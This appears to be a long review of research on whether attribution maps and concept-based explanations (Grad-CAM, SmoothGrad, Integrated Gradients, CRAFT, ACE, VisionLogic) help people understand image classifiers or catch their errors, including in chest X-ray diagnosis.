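The biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by more than 11 percentage points without maps and by 9 points with them. This difference of about 2 points was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a modest benefit remains possible. Accuracy with the ordinary model was also 1.5 points higher when maps were shown, so there is no sign that the maps were especially useful for catching bad advice.

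The map for the age-biased model highlighted bone outside the lungs on the X-ray of a patient without pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had thought such maps were obvious and had expected participants to notice that the model was not working properly. The clinicians lost accuracy mainly by diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have, and the maps did little to prevent this.

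A map that highlights the wrong place is therefore not enough to make a clinician reject a prediction. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two thirds of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased with respect to patients' characteristics. Someone who has never considered that a model might infer age from bone density could take the highlighted bones for a harmless quirk. Training might change that, and so might more experience with the model, because each clinician saw only three biased predictions and had little opportunity to notice a pattern. The participants were also generalists who answered a web survey, and radiologists might have understood the maps better.

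*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* summarises a small experiment in which specialists also gained little from maps. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant.

### Do the maps of wrong predictions look wrong?

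Jabbour and colleagues made sure that misleading predictions came with odd-looking maps. In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues reported a test of whether ordinary errors also come with such maps. They trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). One was convolutional, and the other was a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and exchanges information among them. They tested both networks on X-rays of other NIH patients and on X-rays from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. They counted each pairing of an X-ray with a possible finding, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, as one decision, for a total of 303,768 decisions per network.

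A network reports a finding when its probability $p$ exceeds a threshold $t$. The researchers had used NIH data to set a separate threshold for each finding. Between 47% and 66% of the reported findings were false, depending on the network and the site, so a reader would have needed a warning.

To measure whether a map looks sensible, Chapagai and colleagues had a program outline the lungs and heart, drew a slightly larger region around them, and computed the map's anatomical enrichment:

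$$E = \frac{\text{share of the attribution inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the region covers}}$$

A map that spreads its attribution evenly over the image has an enrichment of 1, and one that puts 80% of its attribution in a region covering half the image has an enrichment of 1.6. If misplaced attribution is a sign of an error, false findings should have lower enrichment than true ones.

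The rival signal was the network's own confidence, in the form of the decision margin, which is the distance between the probability and the threshold on the log-odds scale:

$$m = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Each figure below is the probability that a randomly chosen true reported finding has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 means the score is useless for detecting errors. The enrichment values come from Grad-CAM maps.

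| Network and site | Enrichment | Decision margin |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Convolutional, Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Convolutional, Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.524 | 0.660 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.536 | 0.656 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.522 | 0.681 |

The margin detects errors only modestly well, but it did better than enrichment in every comparison. The convolutional network's maps concentrated on the chest whether the finding was true or false. Fewer than 3% of them had an enrichment below 1, the level of an evenly spread map, so the network's errors rarely came with a map in an obviously wrong place.

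Chapagai and colleagues tested whether enrichment helps detect errors when combined with confidence. They used a statistical model to estimate whether a decision was correct from its margin and from how much the network's output changed when they mirrored the X-ray. They fitted the model on half of the NIH test patients, with and without enrichment as an additional input. For findings that the networks reported, adding enrichment changed the detection score by between −0.023 and +0.005. The confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site, for both reported and unreported findings.

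The largest change was a loss, for the convolutional network in Hanoi. At the NIH, among decisions with similar confidence, those whose maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the model learned to treat high enrichment as a sign of error. In Hanoi, high enrichment went with correct findings, so the rule learned at the NIH was wrong there. Maps from LIME and from SHAP, another attribution method, showed a similar change between the two sites. In Hanoi, keeping only the half of the reported findings with the largest margins lowers the share of false ones from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowers it only to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting by enrichment raises the share from 63.6% to 64.8%.

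The reversal probably came mostly from differences in the mix of findings, since some findings have more concentrated maps than others and some are more often false. Within a single type of finding, enrichment was close to useless at both sites, with typical scores of 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. Label quality may matter too, because the NIH labels came from the text of radiologists' reports and probably missed some real findings, which were then counted as false. But a hospital that installs a classifier does not know its mix of findings and errors in advance, so it could not have predicted the reversal.

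When Chapagai and colleagues refitted the model with labelled cases from each hospital, enrichment still did not clearly improve the detection of false findings, but it did improve the detection of missed ones, by up to 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford. For convolutional networks, missed findings tended to have more concentrated maps than correct negatives, presumably because the network had detected real evidence that fell just short of the threshold.

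Enrichment reduces a map to one fairly crude number. The chest region contains almost everything that radiologists had marked as abnormal, so a map that highlights the wrong lung can score as high as one that highlights the right spot. A radiologist could look closely at the highlighted place, find nothing there and reject the prediction, but enrichment does not capture that check, and no radiologist took part in the study. The study is good evidence against the rule that a finding is trustworthy if the map falls on the chest, but it does not show how often an expert would catch a false finding by checking where the map points.

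Attribution maps may not be very reliable for telling wrong predictions from right ones. On 520 Stanford findings, the brightest point of the convolutional network's Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline 57.5% of the time. When other radiologists marked the most representative point of the same findings, their point fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

### Why a class activation map repeats the class score

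For many convolutional networks, a short calculation shows that part of what a map contains is the class score itself. These networks end in two simple steps. They average each feature map $A^k$ over its $Z$ cells, and then add up the averages with one fixed weight $w_k^c$ per feature map and class, plus a constant $b_c$ called the bias term (which has nothing to do with bias in the sense of relying on a wrong feature):

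$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} \right)$$

The order of the two sums makes no difference to the result, so one can add up the feature maps at each cell first and average over the cells afterwards:

$$S_c - b_c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

The grid $M^c$ is the class activation map. It shows how much each cell contributes to the class, and its mean equals the class score minus the bias term. Chapagai and colleagues credit this observation to Zhou and colleagues, who introduced such maps.

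Grad-CAM gives almost the same picture on these networks. The derivative of $S_c$ with respect to any cell of $A^k$ is $w_k^c / Z$, so Grad-CAM uses this value as the feature map's weight. The Grad-CAM map is then $M^c$ divided by $Z$, with negative values set to zero.

In a grid of four cells with a bias term of zero, the class score is 2 whether the cells of $M^c$ are 8, 0, 0 and 0 or 2, 2, 2 and 2. The total amount of evidence in the map therefore adds no information beyond the score. A confident mistake has a high score, so its map must contain a lot of evidence for the wrong class, and a reader who is reassured by the strong map is counting the same evidence twice.

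The two grids differ in where the evidence lies, which the score does not determine. A map could therefore in principle reveal errors through location, so Chapagai and colleagues had to measure enrichment rather than dismiss it by algebra. For reported findings, enrichment was almost unrelated to the decision margin, so it was not just a proxy for the network's confidence, but it also had little to do with whether the finding was real. The vision transformer does not average its features in this way, so the identity does not apply to it, but its maps were no better at exposing false findings.

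## Proposed reasons why attribution maps do not help with errors

Colin and colleagues tested the same six attribution methods on all three tasks. Several helped with the huskies and the leaves, but none helped with the foxes. Any explanation has to fit both results, and a defect that spoiled every map equally would have caused failure on all three tasks. Colin and colleagues checked three possible causes against their own data: the maps might be unfaithful, they might be too complicated, or they might show where the decisive evidence is but not what it is. Some other researchers suspect that people misread even good maps, and others have proved that some attributions cannot support the conclusions people draw from them.

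### Unfaithful maps

Nobody can learn a classifier's rules from a map that marks the wrong regions. Researchers usually measure faithfulness without human participants, and the most common measure is deletion. A program ranks the pixels by attribution, blanks them out from the highest down, and records the class score after each step. The result is the area under the curve:

$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 s_c\big(x^{(t)}\big)\, dt$$

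Here $x^{(t)}$ is the image without the top fraction $t$ of its pixels, and $s_c$ is the class score on a scale from 0 to 1. If the map is faithful, the score drops sharply at small $t$, so the area is small.

In the toy wolf classifier, snow supplies 2.0 of the 2.5 points and the head supplies 0.5. Suppose each covers half the picture. If a map ranks the snow first, removing the regions in that order lowers the score from 1 to 0.2 and then to 0, and joining these values with straight lines gives an area of 0.35. If a map ranks the head first, the score falls from 1 to 0.8 and then to 0, and the area is 0.65. The smaller area correctly indicates that the first map is more faithful.

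Colin and colleagues computed 1 − Deletion, which is higher for more faithful maps, for every method on all three datasets. The scores on the foxes were not distinct from those on the other two datasets. The relation between faithfulness and utility was weak and, if anything, negative. The least useful methods on the huskies and leaves were among those that score highest on the field's faithfulness tests. Two other faithfulness measures predicted utility no better.

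This result is evidence against the faithfulness measures as much as against the hypothesis. Blanking out pixels produces pictures unlike any the network saw in training, so the classifier's score may fall because the picture is strange rather than because evidence is missing. One variant, ROAR, retrains the classifier after each removal to avoid this. The colour of the blank patches also matters, because a method that uses black to represent "absent" has an advantage when the test paints pixels black. Faithfulness surely matters up to a point, because maps unrelated to the classifier helped nobody. The data show only that differences in measured faithfulness among these six methods do not explain which ones helped.

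Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, set a much lower bar. They asked only whether a map depends on what the network has learned, and they used two checks:

- In the first, they replaced the trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back to the first, and compared the new maps with the original.
- In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. They then compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

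A map that stays the same in either check cannot help anyone debug the network. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed.

In Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input maps of a small bird, the bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of the network were randomized. But the signs of the attributions changed, and the rank correlation between the old and new signed maps dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the outline to the methods' formulas, which multiply a gradient by the pixel values, so the image shows up in the map even if the gradient is noise. They also found that an edge detector, which uses no classifier, produces images strikingly similar to some attribution maps, so a person could easily mistake its output for an explanation.

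However, the checks do not explain the results of the fox experiment. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM both passed the checks, but neither helped people in that experiment. Guided backpropagation, which failed the checks most clearly, was not one of the six methods tested there.

### Replies to the randomization checks

Several researchers have also disputed what the checks prove. Adebayo and his co-authors first made their case in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Sundararajan and Taly replied in *A Note about* (2018). They used Integrated Gradients to make maps of handwritten digits and recomputed them as the network became increasingly random. The method passes the check if one keeps the signs of the attributions. The longer paper by Adebayo and his co-authors partly answers this reply and reports results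 both with and without signs.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task confounds these checks. Their experiments on simple custom tasks suggest that some of the failures come from the tasks rather than the methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran the checks and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomizing the model's weights, but that results can depend on how the weights are randomized.

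*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) is the most thorough reply. It found that guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation do badly on the randomization check but clearly beat plain gradient maps, Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients on a test that measures faithfulness by blurring out regions. The two tests therefore rank the methods in nearly opposite orders, which should not happen if they measure the same quality.

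Part of the problem is the structural similarity index, which researchers use to compare the maps before and after. For two patches $A$ and $B$, one of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a constant. Two unrelated patterns of noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the maps count as completely different. A program that printed fresh random noise every time would therefore pass the check with an excellent score. Plain gradient maps are speckled, so they may owe some of their success to noise.

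Randomizing a network from the top down leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no random layer above them can respond to it either, and a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomization. Some networks also contain connections that copy signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized individual layers of one such network, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map should also change little.

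Binder and colleagues object to using the check as the only criterion for ranking or discarding methods, though they do not question the principle that a map should depend on the network's weights. Guided backpropagation may therefore have been criticized too harshly for failing the check, and plain gradient maps deserve less credit for passing it.

### Maps that are too complicated

An explanation can be perfectly faithful but too complex to use, as a complete printout of a network's weights would be. Colin and colleagues therefore tested whether attribution maps fail because they are too complex for people to understand. They used each map's file size after JPEG compression to approximate its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A smooth blob makes a smaller file than thousands of scattered dots.

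In the husky experiment, simpler maps were clearly more useful, and the simplest method was the most useful. The leaf experiment was inconclusive on this point. The fox maps were no more complex than those in the other two experiments, so complexity cannot explain why the fox experiment was the only one in which everyone failed.

File size is a crude stand-in for human difficulty, as Colin and colleagues acknowledge. A map with two blobs is easy to see but may be hard to interpret. Participants using Grad-CAM spent an average of 169 seconds on the huskies, 155 on the leaves and 269 on the foxes, although Grad-CAM produces the same kind of soft blob every time. They may have seen the blobs easily on the foxes but struggled to make sense of them. But participants using plain gradients took about 205 seconds on both the huskies and the foxes, and Colin and colleagues found no general link between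 time and usefulness.

People prefer simpler maps. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated plain gradient maps from three networks. The first network had ordinary training. The second had adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network and tends to concentrate the map on fewer pixels. The third had adversarial training and a filter that blurs its internal feature maps, which makes the attribution maps steadier. The students rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision. The average rating was 2.08 for the first network, 2.99 for the second and 3.33 for the third.

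But a cleaner map does not necessarily mean a better classifier. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the ordinary network correctly classified 90.9% of unaltered images and the third network only 80.8%. The third network therefore made roughly twice as many errors on these images, though it did far better on images altered to mislead it. Yet when students judged from the maps how much they trusted the classification, their average rating was 2.02 for the ordinary network and 3.14 for the third. They did not know which network had produced which map, and they were not asked to predict an answer. The study shows that training can make maps more convincing, and the ratings give reason to worry that such maps will lead people to trust a less accurate classifier.

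### Ideal maps that people misread

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tested whether people would draw the right conclusions from a perfect map. They wrote simple rules for an artificial "oracle" map that gives away the answer, and compared it with SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and no map. The 42 participants had some machine-learning experience and were divided into seven groups of about six.

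The first task was to choose between two networks that were supposed to detect buses and trains. One had learned from correctly labelled pictures, and the other from pictures in which cars, vans and trucks were labelled "bus or train", so it was really a car detector. Participants studied 32 examples with both networks' answers. They then said which network was more likely to be right about each of 12 new pictures, and which they would install in three situations.

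The oracle maps for this task followed a fixed code:

- If a network detected a bus or train, its map marked a vehicle, or a rectangular region if the picture had no vehicle.
- If it detected none, its map marked some other object.
- If both networks gave the same answer, both maps marked the same object, and the more confident network's map was brighter.

The second task used one network. Participants saw a picture and the network's answer, and predicted whether the answer would change after a program blurred a randomly placed rectangle covering 36% of the picture. The oracle map marked the vehicle when the network had detected one and was otherwise a random scatter, to show that no blur changes a negative answer. This map conveyed the general pattern but was not enough to predict every case.

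Some groups saw maps only while they studied the examples, and others saw them during the test as well. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Map | Shown | Choosing a network | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 67.8 | 56.9 |
| SmoothGrad | Examples only | 80.0 | 65.3 |
| Grad-CAM | Examples only | 68.6 | 63.1 |
| Oracle | Examples only | 72.2 | 54.2 |
| SmoothGrad | Examples and test | 48.9 | 63.3 |
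| Grad-CAM | Examples and test | 66.7 | 58.3 |
| Oracle | Examples and test | 75.6 | 68.1 |

No group differed significantly from the group without maps after correcting for six comparisons per task. The difference closest to significance was that people who saw SmoothGrad maps during the test of the first task did worse than the group without maps (p = .010, against a threshold of .0083).

With groups this small, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the maps have no effect. On the first task, the oracle group that saw maps throughout scored 7.8 points above the group without maps. The published margins of error put the true difference anywhere between a loss of about 5 points and a gain of about 21, and the larger figure is as much as Grad-CAM added on the huskies. The real uncertainty is greater because these margins treat all the answers from one person as independent.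 The sample was too small to detect even fairly large improvements, not just the very small ones that Im and colleagues warn about.

During the test, the oracle maps contained the correct answer to all 12 questions about individual pictures. Anyone who had worked out how the maps encoded the answers would have scored about 90%, even by guessing on the other three questions. The group shown these maps averaged 75.6%, with a margin of error of about 9 points, so at least some of its members had not worked out the code.

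Participants read the maps in different ways. One thought that a network looked for "long horizontal smears", and another that it relied on things with smooth lines. The maps did help some people notice that one network responded to cars, which 41.7% of the oracle users mentioned, compared with 16.7% of people without maps. On the blur task, however, five of the six people without maps noticed that negative answers never changed, while only three of the 24 who saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps did. This gap is unlikely to be chance, even with so few people, and suggests that maps can distract people from a simple pattern in the answers.

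Participants had to work out the oracle's code from 32 examples, so it was not quite an ideal explanation. Telling them the rules in a sentence might have changed the result. A general inability to read maps also does not fit the husky experiment, where crowd workers with no special training learned a great deal from Grad-CAM with only 15 examples. Perhaps people read a map well when the marked region is itself the answer, as with snow, and badly when they have to infer a rule from the region.

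### Where but not what

Colin and colleagues favour a similar explanation. An attribution map shows where the influential pixels are, but not which property of those pixels mattered. If the map marks a fox's ear, the network could be responding to a pointed tip, a broad base or something else about the ear.

A small made-up classifier makes the argument concrete. It scores two kinds of fox from two features, and in one photograph ear = 2 and fur = 1:

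$$S_{\text{kit fox}} = 3 \times \text{ear} + \text{fur} = 7, \qquad S_{\text{red fox}} = 2 \times \text{ear} + \text{fur} = 5$$

The classifier labels the image "kit fox". The ear contributes 6 of the 7 points for kit fox (86%) and 4 of the 5 points for red fox (80%), so both maps highlight the ear, but neither shows which ear shape favors one animal over the other. Subtracting one map from the other cancels the fur's contribution and leaves the ear with the whole 2-point difference. This better explains why the classifier chose kit fox over red fox, but it still only shows where the deciding feature is.

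Now suppose the ear feature measures how broad the ear looks, with negative values for ears narrower than average. A kit fox seen from the side might have ear = −2. The scores become −5 for kit fox and −3 for red fox, so the classifier wrongly answers "red fox". The ear still supplies 86% and 80% of the total size of the contributions, so a map that ignores signs looks the same as it did for the correct answer. A signed map would show that the ear now lowers both scores, but the user would still have to guess that breadth was the reason, and could not predict the next mistake without that guess.

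The argument is also consistent with the cases where maps helped. When a map marks the snow behind a wolf, it shows everything important about the classifier's rule. In the leaf example, the marked veins or margins may differ visibly between the two families, so people can work out the rest of the rule by comparing them.

Colin and colleagues tested this by measuring how alike the marked regions of the two classes look. They cut out patches at the locations that each method ranked highest, and compared patches from one class with patches from the other using LPIPS, a measure based on a neural network that approximates human judgements of similarity. LPIPS is a distance, so they subtracted it from 1. These are the resulting similarity scores:

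| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient map | 0.304 | 0.334 | 0.378 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.292 | 0.411 | 0.388 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.285 | 0.286 | 0.384 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.241 | 0.312 | 0.380 |
| Occlusion | 0.282 | 0.277 | 0.410 |
| Gradient times Input | 0.309 | 0.440 | 0.378 |

The marked regions look most alike in the fox images. Across all 18 combinations of method and dataset, utility scores tend to be lower when the regions look more alike, with a correlation of −0.75 between the published similarity and utility scores. Colin and colleagues suggest that maps may stop being useful beyond some threshold of similarity, however faithful or simple they are.

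Much of this pattern depends on the foxes. Without them, the correlation weakens to −0.59, and similarity accounts for about 35% of the variation in utility instead of 57%. The six fox scores are also not independent, because they all come from the same pair of animals and the same network, which may have been hard to predict for reasons other than similarity.

Integrated Gradients on the leaves is an exception to the proposed threshold. It significantly helped people, even though its similarity of 0.411 is higher than any score on the foxes.

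Within the husky experiment alone, the correlation is −0.97, but it is based on only six methods, and other properties of the maps correlate with utility just as closely. Grad-CAM produces the simplest maps and marks the largest patches of background, so its patches show snow for one class and something else for the other. The data cannot separate the effect of similarity from that of simplicity or coarseness.

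A better test would tell people what the fox classifier detected, not only where, and see whether they could then predict its answers. Concept-based explanations are meant to supply this missing information.

Fel also proposes that the network itself may be the cause, because it may use different evidence than people do. If a classifier tells foxes apart by a texture that people do not notice, even an explanation of what it detects may not help them. The remedy would be to train networks to use the same evidence as people. Fel trained networks to imitate human explanations as well as to give the right labels, and found that they adopted more human-like strategies and became more accurate.

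Training a network to produce maps that highlight what a person would look at does not guarantee that the maps show what the network uses. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026), networks learned to recognise items of clothing pasted onto photographs, with a coloured square, the type of background or a colour tint as a spurious signal. Some training procedures penalised a network when its attribution map strayed from the outline of the clothing. These procedures raised the maps' agreement with the outline by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures with the background removed raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Neither approach reliably made the maps more faithful. A network trained with the penalty could still rely on the spurious signal while its map marks the clothing, which would make its errors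 harder to diagnose.

### What some attributions cannot reveal even in principle

The causes so far leave open the hope that a better method or a more careful user would solve the problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for one important family of methods, some of the conclusions people draw from attributions have no guarantee of being better than random guesses. The family consists of methods with two properties:

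- A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline to the image, as those of Integrated Gradients do. (With several baselines, their average output counts.)
- It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

Integrated Gradients is also linear, and SHAP, another popular method, has both properties. Researchers often present such properties as reasons to trust a method.

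The theorem concerns questions about how a small change in one feature would affect the output, such as whether the output would rise or fall. It makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes in question, as an all-black baseline normally does. The second is that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any given behaviour near the image with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which is usually true of neural networks of reasonable size.

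Now take any two behaviours near the image, such as "rises" and "falls", and any rule for choosing between them from the attribution alone. Let the specificity be the probability that the rule correctly accepts "rises", and the sensitivity the probability that it correctly detects "falls", each for the least favourable model of its kind. Then

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule can guarantee more than a coin does.

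A model with a single input shows why. Take a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1, and compare

$$f(x) = x \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 1.5x & \text{if } x \le 0.8 \\ 2 - x & \text{if } x > 0.8 \end{cases}$$

Suppose two models, $f$ and $g$, each take a single feature and output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input. Completeness requires attributions to sum to the difference between these outputs, so the feature gets an attribution of 1 in both models. But if the input increases to 1.1, $f$ rises to 1.1 and $g$ falls to 0.9. A third model could behave exactly like $f$ near the input but output 1 at the baseline. Its attribution would be 0, even though small changes to the input would affect its output as much as they affect that of $f$. Increasing a feature with a positive attribution can therefore lower the score, and changing a feature with zero attribution can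 still affect it.

The plain gradient distinguishes $f$ from $g$, since it is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. Integrated Gradients loses this information because it sums the gradients between the baseline and the image.

The theorem does not apply to linear models, whose behaviour most methods recover exactly. Of the six methods in the fox experiment, it clearly covers only Integrated Gradients. It also describes only the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues address this last limit with a very simple family of models, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random. They show that, under mild conditions, the sign of a complete and linear attribution is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time for these models.

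They also tested real networks, including ones trained on three sets of small images. For a sample of single pixels, they used attribution methods to predict whether raising the pixel's value would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel. Every method they tried on images, including plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, did about as well as random guessing. The theorem extends to groups of pixels, but few people read a map one pixel at a time, and these experiments do not show how often a map misleads someone about a larger feature such as an ear.

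Changing the input many times and recording the output is a more reliable way to answer such questions. For a group of ten pixels and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of real effects of a given size without false alarms. This is feasible, but only if the user already suspects a specific cause, such as a watermark.

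When two features nearly always occur together, one well-trained model may rely mainly on the first and an equally good model on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The result is relevant to images because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. It matters less to someone diagnosing one finished classifier, who needs the ranking to be faithful to that classifier but doesn't need it to stay the same for others.

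Neither theorem explains why maps failed on the foxes in particular. Both the leaf and fox classifiers are neural networks, so the assumptions of Bilodeau and colleagues should hold for both, yet Integrated Gradients helped people with the leaves. Participants in the leaf task had other information besides attributions, and they had to predict answers for new photographs, not the effect of a small change to an old one.

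## Whether concepts, examples, counterfactual images and error groups do better

If attribution maps fail on the foxes because they show where the decisive evidence is but not what it is, explanations that identify the evidence should succeed there. Concept-based explanations, the main attempt at this, name or show visual patterns that a network uses repeatedly, such as a pointed ear or a patch of snow. Two research teams have evaluated such explanations with the prediction test of Colin and colleagues. Other tools address errors more directly, but fewer have been tested with users.

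### How CRAFT finds concepts

ACE, which Ghorbani and colleagues published in 2019, was an early method for finding concepts automatically. It cuts images of a class into segments, runs each segment through the network, and groups segments that produce similar activations, treating each group as a concept. A segment can belong to only one group, even if it shows both fur and snow. ACE also fills the space around each segment with a uniform value, which can itself affect the activations.

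Fel and colleagues designed CRAFT to avoid both problems. To explain the class "red fox", CRAFT takes images that the network labels "red fox", including those it labels wrongly, because leaving these out could hide the causes of errors. It cuts out random crops, enlarges each one to the normal input size, and records the activations at a late layer. The result is a table $A$ with one row per crop and one column per pattern detector. CRAFT then factorizes this table into two smaller ones that contain no negative numbers:

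$$A \approx U W^{T}, \qquad U \ge 0,\quad W \ge 0$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, which is a fixed combination of detectors. Each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept a crop contains. Here is a small made-up case with three crops, three detectors and two concepts:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 3 \\ 2 & 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

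The first crop contains only the first concept, the second only the second, and the third contains both. If the first crop shows fur and the second shows snow, a person would call the concepts "fur" and "snow". CRAFT displays the crops that contain the most of each concept, and people have to name the concept themselves by working out what those crops have in common.

Late layers can merge several patterns into one, so some concepts look like a jumble. CRAFT can split such a concept by taking the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorizing their activations at an earlier layer. To test whether splitting makes concepts more coherent, Fel and colleagues showed people five crops, one from a different concept. The 37 lay participants found the odd one out 61% of the time with the original concepts and 67% of the time with the split ones. Guessing would give 20%, so the concepts are fairly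 coherent, but even with the split concepts these participants missed the odd crop about a third of the time.

CRAFT ranks concepts by how strongly they affect the class score. It multiplies each concept's coefficient by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, recomputes the score $Y$, and repeats this many times. A concept's importance is its total Sobol index, a measure from the study of complicated simulations:

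$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{variance of } Y \text{ when only } M_i \text{ varies}\big]}{\text{variance of } Y \text{ when everything varies}}$$

In the toy wolf classifier, with head and snow both present, $Y = 0.5\,M_{\text{head}} + 2\,M_{\text{snow}}$. Each $M$ is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it has a variance of 1/12. The head therefore adds 0.25/12 to the total variance and the snow adds 4/12, which gives snow an index of 4/4.25, or 0.94. The index ranks the two concepts correctly but overstates snow's 80% share of the score, because variance depends on the square of each contribution. Variance is also never negative, so the index does not show whether a concept raises or lowers the score.

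The last step is to locate the concepts in a particular image. CRAFT finds the mixture of stored concepts that best reproduces the image's activations. It then applies an attribution method such as Grad-CAM to each coefficient in that mixture, instead of to the class score as usual. This gives a separate map for each concept.

Fel and colleagues illustrate CRAFT with a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a network labelled "shovel". An ordinary attribution map does not explain the mistake. CRAFT identified two concepts, "dirt" and "ski pants", and people who clear snow from a driveway often wear ski pants. This explanation is satisfying, but readers already know the wrong label when they see it, much as with the early Grad-CAM examples that made unreasonable predictions look reasonable.

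### CRAFT and ACE in the prediction test

Fel and colleagues ran the same three tasks as Colin and colleagues with new groups of 22 to 32 people. One group saw ACE concepts, another saw CRAFT concepts without their locations, and a third saw the full CRAFT explanation. These are their utility scores, with the best attribution map on each task for comparison:

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
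|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and locations | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| Best attribution map | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

On the huskies, people who saw the full CRAFT explanation predicted 94.5% of the classifier's answers, compared with 82.5% for people who saw Grad-CAM and 61.6% for people without explanations. Individual scores vary a good deal, but the 12-point lead over Grad-CAM is larger than the margin of error of roughly 7 points. Nearly everyone in the CRAFT group must have discovered that the background mattered.

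The leaf result is less impressive, since CRAFT's users averaged 86.1% and SmoothGrad's averaged 85.0%, a difference too small to rank one method above the other.

On the foxes, the full CRAFT group averaged 52.2% and the ACE group 47.0%, while people without explanations had averaged 59.9%. The network was wrong on half of these images, so both concept groups did about as well as guessing. If scores varied between people about as much as in the original fox experiment, the margin of error is about 6 points, and both groups scored below the group without explanations by more than that. However, Fel and colleagues reused the earlier group without explanations, so some of the gap could come from differences between the two sets of participants.

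### VisionLogic

VisionLogic, which first appeared in 2025, starts from individual features of the network rather than mixtures of them. Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object in *VISIONLOGIC* that methods such as ACE and CRAFT find patterns that accompany a prediction without checking that they cause anything inside the network, so their own method includes an intervention on the image.

In its current form, VisionLogic starts with the features $z_j$ that the network passes to its final layer. Feature $j$ adds $w_j^c z_j$ to the score of class $c$. The method adds the features one at a time, from the largest contribution to the smallest, until the predicted class has the highest score. For a ResNet-50, one feature is typically enough.

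The next step turns each selected feature into a yes-or-no rule. For every class, VisionLogic finds the correctly classified training images in which the feature was selected and takes its lowest value among them as a threshold $T_{c,j}$:

$$\text{rule } j \text{ is on for image } x \text{ if } z_j(x) \ge T_{c,j}$$

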